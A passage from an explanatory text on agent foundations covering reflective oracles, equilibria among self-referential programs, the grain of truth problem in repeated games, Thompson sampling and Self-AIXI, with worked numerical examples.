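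In the running example, one door hides a prize and the other hides a tiger. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger door gives −100, and listening gives −1. A growl seems to come from the wrong door 15% of the time. With one move left, opening a door is better than listening if the probability p that it hides the prize satisfies 10p − 100(1 − p) > −1, or p > 0.9. Starting from even odds, one growl raises the probability that the prize is behind the opposite door to only 0.85, but two growls from the same side raise it to about 0.97.

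When a second agent may also open doors, an ordinary POMDP has to represent it as noise, for instance as a 0.1 chance that each door opens on any turn. If an opening puts the tiger behind a random door, two growls from the same door raise the first agent's belief that the tiger is there to only about 0.95. Worse, the noise is a fixed part of the model, so the first agent can't learn anything about who is causing it.

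In an interactive POMDP, the agent has beliefs about pairs, each made up of a physical state and a model of the other agent, and it updates its beliefs about both as observations come in. The model may be as simple as "picks actions at random", or it may be a full type with its own beliefs and preferences. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's agent plays a best response to what it expects the other agent to do. They prefer this approach to looking for a Nash equilibrium because a game may have several equilibria, and an equilibrium doesn't specify what to do if the other player departs from it.

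Since the other agent's beliefs may include beliefs about the first agent, the nesting can go on forever, and a machine can then only approach the best plan in the limit. The computable version stops at a finite level. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) defines a level-0 agent as one with beliefs about the physical state alone, and a level-l agent as one with beliefs about the physical state and about models of the other agent at level l − 1. When the agents can see the state, the computation needed for planning grows only in proportion to the number of levels, according to *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013). But at any level l, two level-l agents are outside each other's hypothesis classes, just as two agents on the same rung of the ladder of oracles are.

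To fix this, an agent has to give some probability to others who reason exactly as it does. In the guessing game this is easy. Suppose a player thinks half of the others are like her and half guess at random. Her guess x must satisfy x = 2/3 × (x/2 + 50/2), so she guesses 25, as does anyone who reasons the same way. She no longer needs a lower level to start from, but her own answer appears on both sides of the equation. Nora and Pavel are each certain that the other is an equal, and their corresponding equations have no solution unless they are allowed to randomise.

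## Letting agents consult a shared reflective oracle

Nora and Pavel can each be right about the other if both randomise, but programs that try to predict each other by running each other still never halt. They can instead consult a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that have access to the same oracle, and may answer at random in borderline cases. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the idea so that an agent could treat other players as ordinary parts of its environment, without needing a separate list of them.

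### Queries and answers

A query consists of a machine T, an input x and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p. The machine may toss coins, and it may consult the oracle itself. (Fallenstein and colleagues leave out the input, since one can always write it into the machine's code.) Suppose for now that T is certain to halt and output 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if, for every such query,

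- it answers yes when P(T(x) = 1) > p,
- it answers no when P(T(x) = 1) < p,
- it answers yes with any probability at all when P(T(x) = 1) = p.

T's output may depend on the oracle's answers, so these probabilities depend on the oracle too. The definition is therefore a consistency condition that only some oracles meet. The oracle uses fresh randomness for each call, even if a machine repeats a query, so the probability of a yes for each query completely describes the oracle.

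If T tosses a fair coin, the oracle must answer yes for every threshold below 1/2 and no for every threshold above it, but at exactly 1/2 it may give either answer. A single answer therefore never reveals that a probability lies exactly at the threshold. This small limit on what the oracle reveals is enough to block the diagonal argument.

### The contrarian machine

Let d be a machine that obtains its own source code, queries the oracle about that code with threshold 1/2, and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability a, d outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

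1. Suppose 1 − a > 1/2. The oracle must then say yes, so a = 1 and 1 − a = 0, a contradiction.
2. Suppose 1 − a < 1/2. The oracle must then say no, so a = 0 and 1 − a = 1, again a contradiction.
3. The only remaining value is a = 1/2. The query is then exactly at the threshold, where the definition allows any answer.

So every reflective oracle has to answer yes to this query with probability 0.5, because d uses the threshold 0.5. By the same reasoning, a contrarian machine that asks about threshold 0.4 forces the oracle to say yes with probability 0.6.

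A more elaborate machine might ask the same question three times and output 1 if at most one answer is yes, and 0 otherwise. Its probability of outputting 1 is then (1 − a)³ + 3a(1 − a)², which falls from 1 to 0 as a rises and equals 1/2 at a = 1/2, so the oracle again has a consistent answer. A machine could rule out every consistent answer only if its output probability jumped across the threshold as a changed. This can't happen with any fixed number of calls, because the output probability is then a polynomial in a and therefore continuous.

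### Why a reflective oracle exists

An oracle has to answer infinitely many queries about machines that ask about each other, and all its answers must be consistent at once. To prove that this is possible, Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate oracle by two tables. The first, yes(T, p), gives the probability of a yes to each query. The second, out(T), gives the probability that each machine outputs 1. They treat a machine that has taken one step as a new machine, and revise the tables by these rules:

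1. yes(T, p) becomes 1 if out(T) > p, and 0 if out(T) < p. If the two are equal, it may become anything from 0 to 1.
2. If T halts at its next step, out(T) becomes 1 or 0, according to its output.
3. If T takes an ordinary step and becomes N, out(T) becomes out(N).
4. If T tosses a coin or consults the oracle, out(T) becomes the average of the values for the two possible next machines. The weights are the coin's probabilities or the relevant entry in the first table.

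If a pair of tables is a permitted revision of itself, the first table describes a reflective oracle. Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires the permitted revisions of any pair of tables to form a convex set, so any weighted average of two permitted revisions must also be permitted. The oracle therefore has to be able to randomise. If it could only give a definite yes or no at the threshold, the only permitted values there would be 0 and 1, and the contrarian machine shows that there would then be no fixed point. The proof already has a link to game theory, because John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

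### Machines that may run forever

Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and runs forever with probability 0.3. The oracle must still answer yes for thresholds below 0.5 and no for thresholds above 0.8. The width of the range between them, 0.3, is the probability that the machine runs forever.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, require the oracle to have a single switching point q in this range. The oracle answers yes below q and no above it, and may randomise at q. In effect, it divides the missing 0.3 between the two outputs so that their probabilities, q for 1 and 1 − q for 0, add up to 1. If the machine always halts, q is its probability of outputting 1. For machines with more than two possible outputs, Wyeth and colleagues require one switching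 point for each output, and these must add up to 1.

Any machine with access to the oracle can find q by binary search. It asks about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. After k questions, it has narrowed q to an interval of length 2⁻ᵏ. If it asks about q itself, the answer may be random, but either answer leaves q as an endpoint of the remaining interval.

The oracle's answers don't reliably show whether a program halts. Take a machine that runs a program h and outputs 1 if h ever stops. If h halts, then q = 1. But if h runs forever, the machine never outputs anything, so q can be anything from 0 to 1, including 1.

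### A best response from one query

To use the oracle for decisions, Fallenstein and colleagues describe the world with a program that contains the agent's own program. To evaluate actions causally, the modeller also supplies a variant W(a), which models what would happen if the agent's output were replaced by a and everything else worked as before. W may toss coins to represent the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, and may contain other agents. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a utility function u with values between 0 and 1.

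The agent can't simply run W(0) and W(1) and compare the results, because the other agents in W may be trying to do the same. Instead one writes a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

Averaged over the randomness in W, this probability is above 1/2 if action 1 has the higher expected utility, below 1/2 if action 0 does, and exactly 1/2 if they tie. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. For example, if action 0 pays $20, action 1 pays $15 and utility is the payment divided by 20, E outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0.

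The agent makes one oracle call and stops without ever running E, so a world program that contains the agent can safely run it, and two such agents can be in each other's world programs without an infinite regress. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agent maximises expected utility if and only if the oracle answers this one query reflectively. An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then compares the better one with the third, and so on.

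### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

Suppose that in matching pennies the row player earns 2 for a match on heads and 1 for a match on tails, while the column player earns 1 for any mismatch.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Both players are one-query agents, with heads as action 1. Let r be the probability that the row player shows heads and c the probability that the column player does. Halving the row player's payoffs puts them between 0 and 1 without affecting her preferences. Heads is then worth c to her and tails (1 − c)/2, so her machine E outputs 1 with probability

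(c − (1 − c)/2 + 1) / 2 = (3c + 1) / 4,

which is above 1/2 when c > 1/3. For the column player, heads is worth 1 − r and tails r, so his machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − r, which is above 1/2 when r < 1/2.

1. If c > 1/3, the oracle must say yes to the row player, so r = 1. It must then say no to the column player, so c = 0, a contradiction.
2. If c < 1/3, it must say no to the row player, so r = 0. It must then say yes to the column player, so c = 1, again a contradiction.
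3. So c = 1/3. Since the column player's answer is therefore random, his query must be exactly at the threshold, and r = 1/2.

The row player shows heads half the time and expects a payoff of 2/3 from either side of the coin. The column player shows heads a third of the time and expects 1/2. Each player's mix depends on the other's payoffs, so the larger prize for matching on heads makes the column player show heads less often but doesn't change how often the row player does.

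In ordinary matching pennies, it was unclear why an indifferent player would choose exactly the equilibrium probability. These agents never choose a probability, because each makes one query and acts on the answer. The oracle's answers have the right probabilities because no others are consistent. This explains how best-responding programs randomise, but they rely on the oracle to supply the equilibrium probabilities.

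### Nash equilibrium, once and over time

The same reasoning applies to any finite game played by n one-query agents whose world program consists of the game's payoffs. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their n queries reflectively. They also show that for every Nash equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

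Wyeth and colleagues prove a version for games that go on forever, in which each player sees only part of what happens and later rewards count for less. Given the other players' strategies, an agent can use the oracle to estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes by looking ahead a finite number of rounds, because discounting limits how much the remaining rounds can add. But no estimate can show that two actions are exactly equal in value, so an agent that relied on estimates might never finish comparing them. The agent therefore makes the final comparison with an oracle query at threshold 1/2, as in the one-shot game.

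Wyeth and colleagues prove that any computable game of this kind has strategies that machines with the oracle can carry out, each optimal given the others. The strategies have to refer to one another's code, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible. They are optimal after every possible history, including those that never occur in play, so they form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which excludes threats that a player wouldn't want to carry out. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, had already stated the theorem for agents with two actions.

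In these theorems, the players know one another's programs. Players who have to learn how the others behave also need a prior that includes those others, and the oracle helps to construct one.

### Approximating the oracle

The fixed-point theorem shows that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't provide a way to find one. Leike and colleagues describe a search whose successive guesses converge to one, so at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable.

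The search first lists all possible queries. At stage k, it has a table with a provisional probability of a yes for each of the first k queries, rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. To test the table, it runs the machines in those queries for k steps on every sequence of coin tosses, using the table to answer their oracle calls. A run that takes longer or makes a query outside the table counts as giving no output. The search also discounts each answer slightly to allow for rounding. The output probabilities it calculates are therefore lower bounds. The table fails if one of these bounds already puts a machine's output probability above or below a query's threshold and the table doesn't give the answer this requires.

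If a table passes, the search looks for a finer table that covers one more query and stays close to the old entries. If every such table fails, the search backtracks. It never runs out of candidates, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded versions pass at every stage. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the search revises its choice of table there only finitely often. The surviving tables converge to a reflective oracle. Every computable game therefore also has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in limit-computable strategies.

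Nobody can tell when an answer has settled, and a better proof couldn't fix this, because no reflective oracle is computable. Suppose one were. A machine could then calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle says yes when asked whether that same machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The machine outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Since it is deterministic, the oracle's answer must be a definite yes or no, and an error of at most 1/3 is small enough to tell these apart. The machine therefore always does the opposite of what the oracle says, which is a contradiction. Unlike the machine d, which could only sample a random answer, this machine calculates the probability behind the answer. A computable bound on how long the search takes to settle would make the oracle computable, so no such bound exists.

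*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, uses a similar argument to show that no single machine can decide halting when given an arbitrary reflective oracle. Such a machine, given the limit-computable oracle, could calculate that oracle's probabilities and contradict them. Particular reflective oracles can be much more powerful. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an oracle may complete a non-halting machine in any way, so those completions could encode the solution to the halting problem.

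Leike and colleagues suggest that their approximation might lead to practical methods. This is more plausible for small sets of agents. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a finite set of n queries whose machines call the oracle only about one another, at most B times each. They turn it into an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players, and any Nash equilibrium of that game gives reflective answers. For the pennies game above, n = 2 and B = 2, because each player's machine E samples the other player once for heads and once for tails, so the two-player game becomes one with ten players. Existing algorithms for finding equilibria can therefore replace the oracle in such cases, although no fast general algorithm is known.

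### How the oracle selects an equilibrium

Suppose the two friends who want only to eat together are one-query agents, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. If the second friend goes to North with probability q, the first friend's machine E outputs 1, for North, with probability (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q. The second friend's machine works the same way. Three sets of answers are consistent. Both friends always go to North, both always go to South, or each goes to North half the time, in which case they meet only half the time.

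The modeller's choice of oracle determines which of these happens, though the modeller may not notice. The friends' programs, beliefs and preferences don't settle it. The outcomes don't have to follow any rule either. Under the same oracle, one pair of friends may go to North and another pair, whose programs differ only in layout, to South, because different source code means different queries. This weakens the claim that reflective oracles provide a foundation for game theory. They explain how programs can play an equilibrium but, like the classical theory, not which equilibrium they will play.

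One response is to accept only some reflective oracles. The *mirix stanford report* adapts a standard refinement of Nash equilibrium, the trembling-hand equilibrium, in which each player's choice must still be a best response when everyone has a tiny chance of acting at random. The oracle version adds a little noise to the calls and lets it shrink to zero. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. The refinement excludes it because any chance that the other will choose A makes A strictly better. But the refinement doesn't help the two friends, because it allows all three of their equilibria.

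A more ambitious idea is to look for oracles that select cooperative equilibria. *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* extends an existence proof for such oracles from strategies to the tables of the fixed-point argument. But its construction of an actual reflective oracle that makes the agents play a chosen equilibrium requires strategies to vary continuously, which the paper describes as by far the least realistic assumption. Best responses are often discontinuous. In ordinary matching pennies, for example, the row player's best response jumps from tails to heads as the other player's chance of showing heads passes 1/2.

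### Why the agents have to share one oracle

Suppose the first friend consults an oracle under which both friends go to North, and the second consults one under which both go to South. Both oracles are reflective, and each friend plays a best response to its own oracle's prediction, but the friends never meet. The first friend's oracle correctly describes what the second friend's program would do if it used the same oracle, but the second friend's program uses a different one.

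The players in the pennies game can use separate oracles without a problem, because the game has only one equilibrium and every reflective oracle gives the same mix. Sharing an oracle matters when a game has several equilibria, as the friends' game does, and it accounts for much of the agents' success there. Giving each player an oracle that also answers questions about the others' oracles doesn't avoid the assumption that the players share one. Wyeth and colleagues note that all the oracles' answers would then have to be consistent with one another, and they end up using a single oracle.

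They call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for people in general. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. It is also easier to defend for one agent that uses the same oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings. The world needn't use an oracle, since the oracle can also describe every computable process.

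### Defecting against a copy

Suppose two copies of the one-query agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with defection as action 1 and payoffs divided by 3. Defecting is better by 1/3 whatever the other copy does, so E outputs 1 with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. Every reflective oracle therefore answers yes, and both copies defect. Although they run the same program, consult the same oracle and are certain to make the same move, each gets 1 before scaling, when mutual cooperation would have given each 2.

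This follows from W(a), which replaces one agent's action but not the other's. Suppose the modeller instead writes a W(a) that replaces the output of both copies, because they are the same program. Cooperating is then worth 2/3 and defecting 1/3, so E outputs 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3. The oracle returns no and both copies cooperate, which is also the outcome the new W describes. The oracle and the agent's rule are the same in both cases. The oracle compares the two worlds the modeller describes, and it cannot determine which description of the untaken action is right.

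## Giving learning agents a prior that includes one another

Players who can't read one another's programs can predict one another only from past moves. In rock, paper, scissors, a player whose opponent has mostly chosen rock has good reason to choose paper, although both players randomise in the Nash equilibrium. It isn't obvious that players who learn this way ever reach an equilibrium.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

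Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows her own payoffs and sees every move. She has a prior over her opponents' strategies, where a strategy gives the probability of each possible next move after every possible history. She updates by Bayes' rule and maximises her expected payoff, discounting later rounds. Her prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies that the others actually follow.

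If every player's prior contains a grain of truth, then for any ε > 0 there is almost surely a round after which play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies.

The bound on a mixture's logarithmic loss shows why such players learn. If a player's prior assigns weight w to the opponent's true strategy, her total expected loss exceeds that of someone who knows the strategy by at most ln(1/w). When the opponent has two moves, each forecast that is wrong by more than ε adds at least 2ε² to this expected excess, so the expected number of such forecasts over the whole game is at most ln(1/w)/(2ε²). For w = 1/1000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 345. Once the forecasts are good, each player's strategy is close to a best response to what the others are actually doing.

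However, a player may forecast what happens well and still be wrong forever about how the others would respond to a move she never makes. The theorem therefore describes the players' moves, not their strategies. As long as everyone knows the payoffs, such a mistake doesn't invalidate the conclusion, because the same moves would also be an equilibrium among players who would respond as she expects.

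### A class that contains its own best responses

Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategy gₖ cooperates before round k and defects from then on, but if the other player defects earlier, it starts defecting permanently in the next round. The strategy g∞ never defects first, but defects forever once the other player has defected. Game theorists call these grim-trigger strategies. Suppose a player is sure that her opponent uses one of them.

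1. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so she should too.
2. Until then, both have always cooperated, so all she has to decide is when, if ever, to defect first.

Whatever her prior over the class, some gₖ is therefore a best response. For example, suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and she gives probability x to g₅ and 1 − x to g∞. Counting from round 4, she earns 3 + 9 = 12 by defecting at once and 20 − 9.9x on average by never defecting first. She plays g∞ if x is below about 0.81 and g₄ if x is above that. If both players' priors give every gₖ some weight, both priors contain a grain of truth. The players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever, depending on their priors.

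Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property. Suppose the player gives probability 0.6 to g₅ and 0.4 to tit-for-tat. Her best plan is to defect in round 5, when the opponent probably will too. If the opponent cooperates in that round, it must be tit-for-tat, so she cooperates from round 6 on, even though it will defect once in response. From round 4, this plan earns 14.3 on average, compared with 14.1 for never defecting first and 12 for defecting at once. But the plan is neither a grim trigger nor tit-for-tat, so a prior over the enlarged class gives it no weight.

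The grain of truth problem is to find a rich class of strategies that contains best responses to priors over the class itself. A class that contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium has the grain of truth property, but it leaves nothing to learn. The class of all strategies is too large, because it is uncountable and no prior can give every strategy positive probability.

### A natural prior that fails

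In matching pennies, an obvious prior is that the other player tosses a coin of unknown bias. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) uses this prior to show how hard the condition is to meet. Suppose both players care only about the current round and start with a uniform prior over the bias. After seeing the other show h heads in n rounds, each player gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the row player has seen one head and two tails, she gives heads a probability of 2/5, so she is certain to show tails.

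The column player reasons in the same way, so his next move is also certain except when his forecast is exactly 1/2. Neither player randomizes, and each player's prior gives probability zero to the other's actual strategy. In the long run each shows heads about half the time, as they would in equilibrium, but they have not reached it, because each keeps forecasting about 50% when the other is certain to show a particular side.

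### Nachbar's impossibility results

The coin prior is not a special case. In many repeated games, as Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed, players whose beliefs are diverse in a sense he calls neutrality will each choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised this to an incompatibility between learnability, consistency and a diversity condition. Wyeth and colleagues set out the assumptions as four conditions on a class of strategies:

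- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- Caution and symmetry: the class is closed under simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails.
- Purity: for some fixed ε > 0, every randomising strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class that only makes moves to which the original gives probability above ε.
- Consistency: each player has a near-best response in the class.

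No class meets all four conditions in matching pennies. The same is true in other games where no action is always at least as good as the rest and a player does worse by committing to a definite move first than by moving second. For matching pennies, the reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. By consistency, the class contains a strategy s that is a best response to the row player's beliefs. Suppose that s is deterministic.
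2. By symmetry, the class contains a strategy for the column player that always shows the opposite of what s would show.
3. By learnability, a row player who faces this opponent comes to predict its moves, and a best response would then match them.
4. But s never matches them, so s is not a best response after all.

If s randomises, the column player can instead play the opposite of what the deterministic counterpart of s would play. The row player then mismatches with probability above ε in every round, although she could predict the column player's coin. This is the diagonal argument again, except that the players learn from moves instead of reading source code. A player who can learn every strategy in such a class must herself use a strategy outside it.

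Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, weakens the demand for learnability. He argues that for play to converge to equilibrium, players need to be able to learn optimal play, but not every possible strategy. He shows that this weaker condition is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games like the one between the two friends who want to eat together.

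### Foster and Young's impossibility result

Nachbar's results depend on which strategies the players consider. Foster and Young's theorem allows any beliefs and any way of learning from observed moves, but assumes the players are unsure of each other's payoffs. In their example, the winner of each round gets a snack that depends on how the coins fell, and neither player knows the other's tastes.

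Suppose the row player gets 1 + a for a match on heads, 1 for a match on tails and −1 for a mismatch, where a is a small number drawn at random before play begins. Only she knows a. The column player's payoffs contain similar private numbers. Suppose also that both players care only about the current round.

1. If both players forecast well, at least one of them must be randomising. Otherwise each would foresee the other's definite move and, as in the lunch problem, one of them would want to change.
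2. If it is the row player who randomises, she must be exactly indifferent. If she gives heads probability c, showing heads is worth c(2 + a) − 1 to her and showing tails 1 − 2c. These are equal only if c = 2/(4 + a).
3. Her forecast depends only on past moves, since her own payoffs tell her nothing about his. There are finitely many histories of each length, so she has only countably many possible forecasts. If a comes from a continuous distribution, the probability that any of them ever equals 2/(4 + a) is zero.

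The same holds for the column player, so in every round at least one player forecasts badly. James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future.

Foster and Young extended the result to players with any discount factors below 1. This is harder because patient players might follow predictable patterns that don't require them to randomise, and whether a player is indifferent between actions now depends on all later rounds. They prove that if both players forecast well, both must randomise for many rounds in a row, which again happens only for a set of payoffs with probability zero. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses every action, as long as the random changes to the payoffs are small enough. For almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play never settles near a Nash equilibrium.

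Here, "learning to predict" means that the average squared error of the forecasts goes to zero, so occasional mistakes are allowed. Correct beliefs about how payoffs vary across possible opponents don't help. They can converge to an equilibrium, but they describe the average over all the opponents consistent with past play, and they give bad predictions for almost every actual opponent.

### A class built on one oracle

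Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that a machine with access to a particular reflective oracle can carry out. This class includes every computable strategy. To solve the grain of truth problem, the class must also contain something that works as a mixture of all its members, and a best response to that mixture.

The first step is to list the strategies in the class. Some machines may run forever, but the oracle completes their probabilities, so every machine yields a proper strategy. Listing all the machines therefore lists the whole class.

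Next, give each strategy π a positive weight w(π). Wyeth and colleagues look for a strategy ζ in the class such that, for every π and every history,

ζ(history) ≥ w(π) × π(history),

where π(history) is the probability that π makes the moves in the history, given what it has seen. They call such a ζ dominant. (This is unrelated to the usual sense of "dominant" in game theory.) The bound on bad forecasts needs only this inequality, so a player who uses ζ as her model of an opponent learns to predict any strategy in the class.

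If the weights add up to 1 and a machine can estimate them to any precision, ζ can be the weighted average. But when a prior favours short programs, its weights usually add up to less than 1, and a machine can approximate them only from below. The probability of the next move is then the same kind of ratio that made Solomonoff's predictions hard to compute. Wyeth and colleagues avoid the problem with a machine Q that refers to itself.

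1. Q obtains its own source code, as Kleene's theorem allows.
2. It estimates ζ(past), the probability that its own completed strategy ζ gives to the moves so far. It does this by binary search with the oracle, without running itself.
3. It adds up w(π) × π(past, then a) over all π, divides by ζ(past), and makes move a with the resulting probability.
4. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the oracle divides the rest among the moves. The result is ζ.

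In step 3, Q can approximate the sum from below and the denominator to any precision, so it can also approximate their ratio from below, which is enough to sample a move. The computation is not circular, because the denominator involves only earlier rounds.

For example, suppose ζ(past) is 0.5 and the weighted sums are 0.2 for heads and 0.25 for tails. Q then shows heads with probability 0.4 and tails with probability 0.5, and gives no output with probability 0.1. The oracle might raise the probabilities of heads and tails to 0.45 and 0.55. The completed strategy then gives the longer histories probabilities of 0.225 and 0.275, both above the weighted sums. The oracle can only add to Q's probabilities, so the histories' probabilities never fall below the weighted sums in any round, and ζ is dominant.

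If a player models each opponent with ζ, a machine with the oracle can estimate the probabilities of the environment she faces. She can therefore find a best response by querying the oracle, as the one-query agents do, which puts her strategy in the class too. Every player's model thus gives positive weight to the others' actual strategies, as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires. In any computable repeated game, such players almost surely end up playing approximately as in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care about little beyond the current round eventually show heads about half the time.

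### Which assumptions fail

The class satisfies three of the conditions in Nachbar's result, but not purity. To show that purity fails, Wyeth and colleagues list all machines as T₁, T₂ and so on, and define a contrarian strategy. In round t, it queries the oracle on whether Tₜ would show heads with probability above 1/2 after the moves so far, and then shows the opposite side. Each deterministic strategy in the class is the strategy of some machine Tₜ. Because that strategy is deterministic, the oracle's answer in round t is definite, and the contrarian strategy is certain to show the other side. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore makes at least one move that the contrarian strategy has no chance of making at that point.

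This also explains how Bayesian players can converge to a randomised equilibrium. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, but to carry it out she needs a rule for breaking exact ties between actions, and the oracle's answers never reveal which ties are exact. Deterministic best responses are therefore typically outside the class, and the best responses inside it break ties using the oracle's random answers.

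Foster and Young's theorem remains true, but the players who converge are among the exceptions that its "almost all" allows. Wyeth and colleagues assume that payoffs are computable. There are only countably many computable numbers, so a number drawn from a continuous distribution is computable with probability zero.

They still randomise only when they are exactly indifferent, which in the example above requires the row player's forecast to equal 2/(4 + a). This is possible because the mixture ζ includes machines that sometimes never halt, and the oracle can complete them in a way that gives the two actions equal value. No practical approximation will hit such a value exactly. But the impossibility theorem also assumes exact maximisation, since a player willing to give up a tiny gain could randomise without being indifferent, so neither theorem establishes what approximate maximisers would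 do.

### Unknown games and Thompson sampling

Leike and colleagues also consider agents that, unlike the players so far, know neither the payoffs nor that other players exist. Each agent has a prior over all environments that machines with the oracle can compute, and these include the true environment, with the other agents in it. Even so, Bayes-optimal agents may never approach an equilibrium, because they may never try the actions that would correct their beliefs.

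In their example, the row player in matching pennies endlessly repeats heads, heads, tails, and the column player always shows heads. A win scores 1 and a loss 0. The row player wins 2/3 of the rounds and the column player 1/3, although each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern.

Both can be Bayes-optimal if their priors are what Leike and colleagues call dogmatic. Suppose the column player pairs every world he considers with a bleak version that behaves identically until he shows tails, then gives him zero reward forever. If he thinks each bleak version is 99 times as likely as the original, he expects at most 0.01 per round on average from showing tails and about 1/3 from heads. He therefore keeps showing heads. As long as he does, the two versions predict the same observations, so the odds between them stay at 99 to 1. His forecasts of what he will see become accurate,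 but he never learns what tails would bring.

When the players know the game, a player's false fears about the other still lead to play that matches some equilibrium in which those fears are justified. Here the column player's fear is about the payoffs, and no equilibrium of the real game justifies it.

Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933, adds the missing exploration.

1. Draw one possible world at random, according to its current probability.
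2. For a set number of rounds, follow the best strategy for that world, as if it were certainly the real one.
3. Update the probabilities and draw again.

The number of rounds must be large enough that later rewards make up only a small share of the remaining discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a share of 10%, this takes 22 rounds, since 0.9²² is about 0.098. The share has to shrink towards zero over time, so later draws last longer.

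On average, the column player draws a world without the penalty once in every 100 draws. When the best strategy for that world includes showing tails, he tries it, and the first reward he gets afterwards rules out the worlds with the penalty. The drawback is that he has to act against his own beliefs, which give 99% probability to tails being a disaster.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value still available goes to zero. This guarantee is reassuring only where the agent can recover from its mistakes. If the bleak world were real, the agent would eventually show tails and lose everything, but it would count as optimal from then on because no strategy could do better.

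Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game, if all the agents use asymptotically optimal strategies from the class, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response converges to 1. Since some reflective oracles are limit-computable, limit-computable strategies can achieve this. The agents don't generally reach a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because they don't learn about situations that never arise.

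### Corrections and open problems

Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that convergence for Bayesian players in known repeated games follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. But the theorem requires a class of strategies, and they had constructed only a class of environments. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, supply the class of strategies and the missing proof. They also correct the claim that the players must know that the others are Bayesian. Each player's prior only has to cover what the others do. Their version allows more than two actions, and they prove that Thompson sampling stays within the class only for priors that add up to 1 and that a machine can estimate. If a prior adds up to less than 1, the draw in step 1 may produce no world.

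All these results still depend on a shared oracle, and they give no rate of convergence. They limit the number of bad forecasts but not how late those forecasts come, and the limit grows with the length of the opponent's program. If a 1,000-bit program has prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound allows about 35,000 rounds with forecast errors above 0.1.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also requires each player's beliefs about different opponents to be independent. A player who learns that one opponent runs a certain program therefore can't treat this as evidence that another runs it too, even if the two are copies. The prior over whole environments used with Thompson sampling doesn't require this independence, so it can represent opponents who collude. In both settings, however, the agent's prior describes only what lies outside the agent, so its own choice of action gives it no evidence about what a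 copy of itself will do in the same round.

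## Making the agent predict its own actions

An agent can learn about a copy of itself from its own choices only if its hypotheses also cover its own behaviour. The first universal agents to predict themselves did so to avoid planning, rather than to learn about copies of themselves.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI values an action by working out the best plan for everything that might follow it. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant that instead predicts its own future actions. It has two Bayesian mixtures, ξ over environments and ζ over the policies it might be running. For each action, it calculates the reward to expect if it takes that action now and then behaves as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward.

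At first this amounts to looking one step ahead. But as the agent keeps choosing actions this way, ζ learns to predict that it will continue to do so. When the agent then looks one step ahead using a forecast that already includes such a step, the effect is of planning two steps ahead. ζ learns to predict this behaviour too, and the effective planning horizon keeps growing. Under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's.

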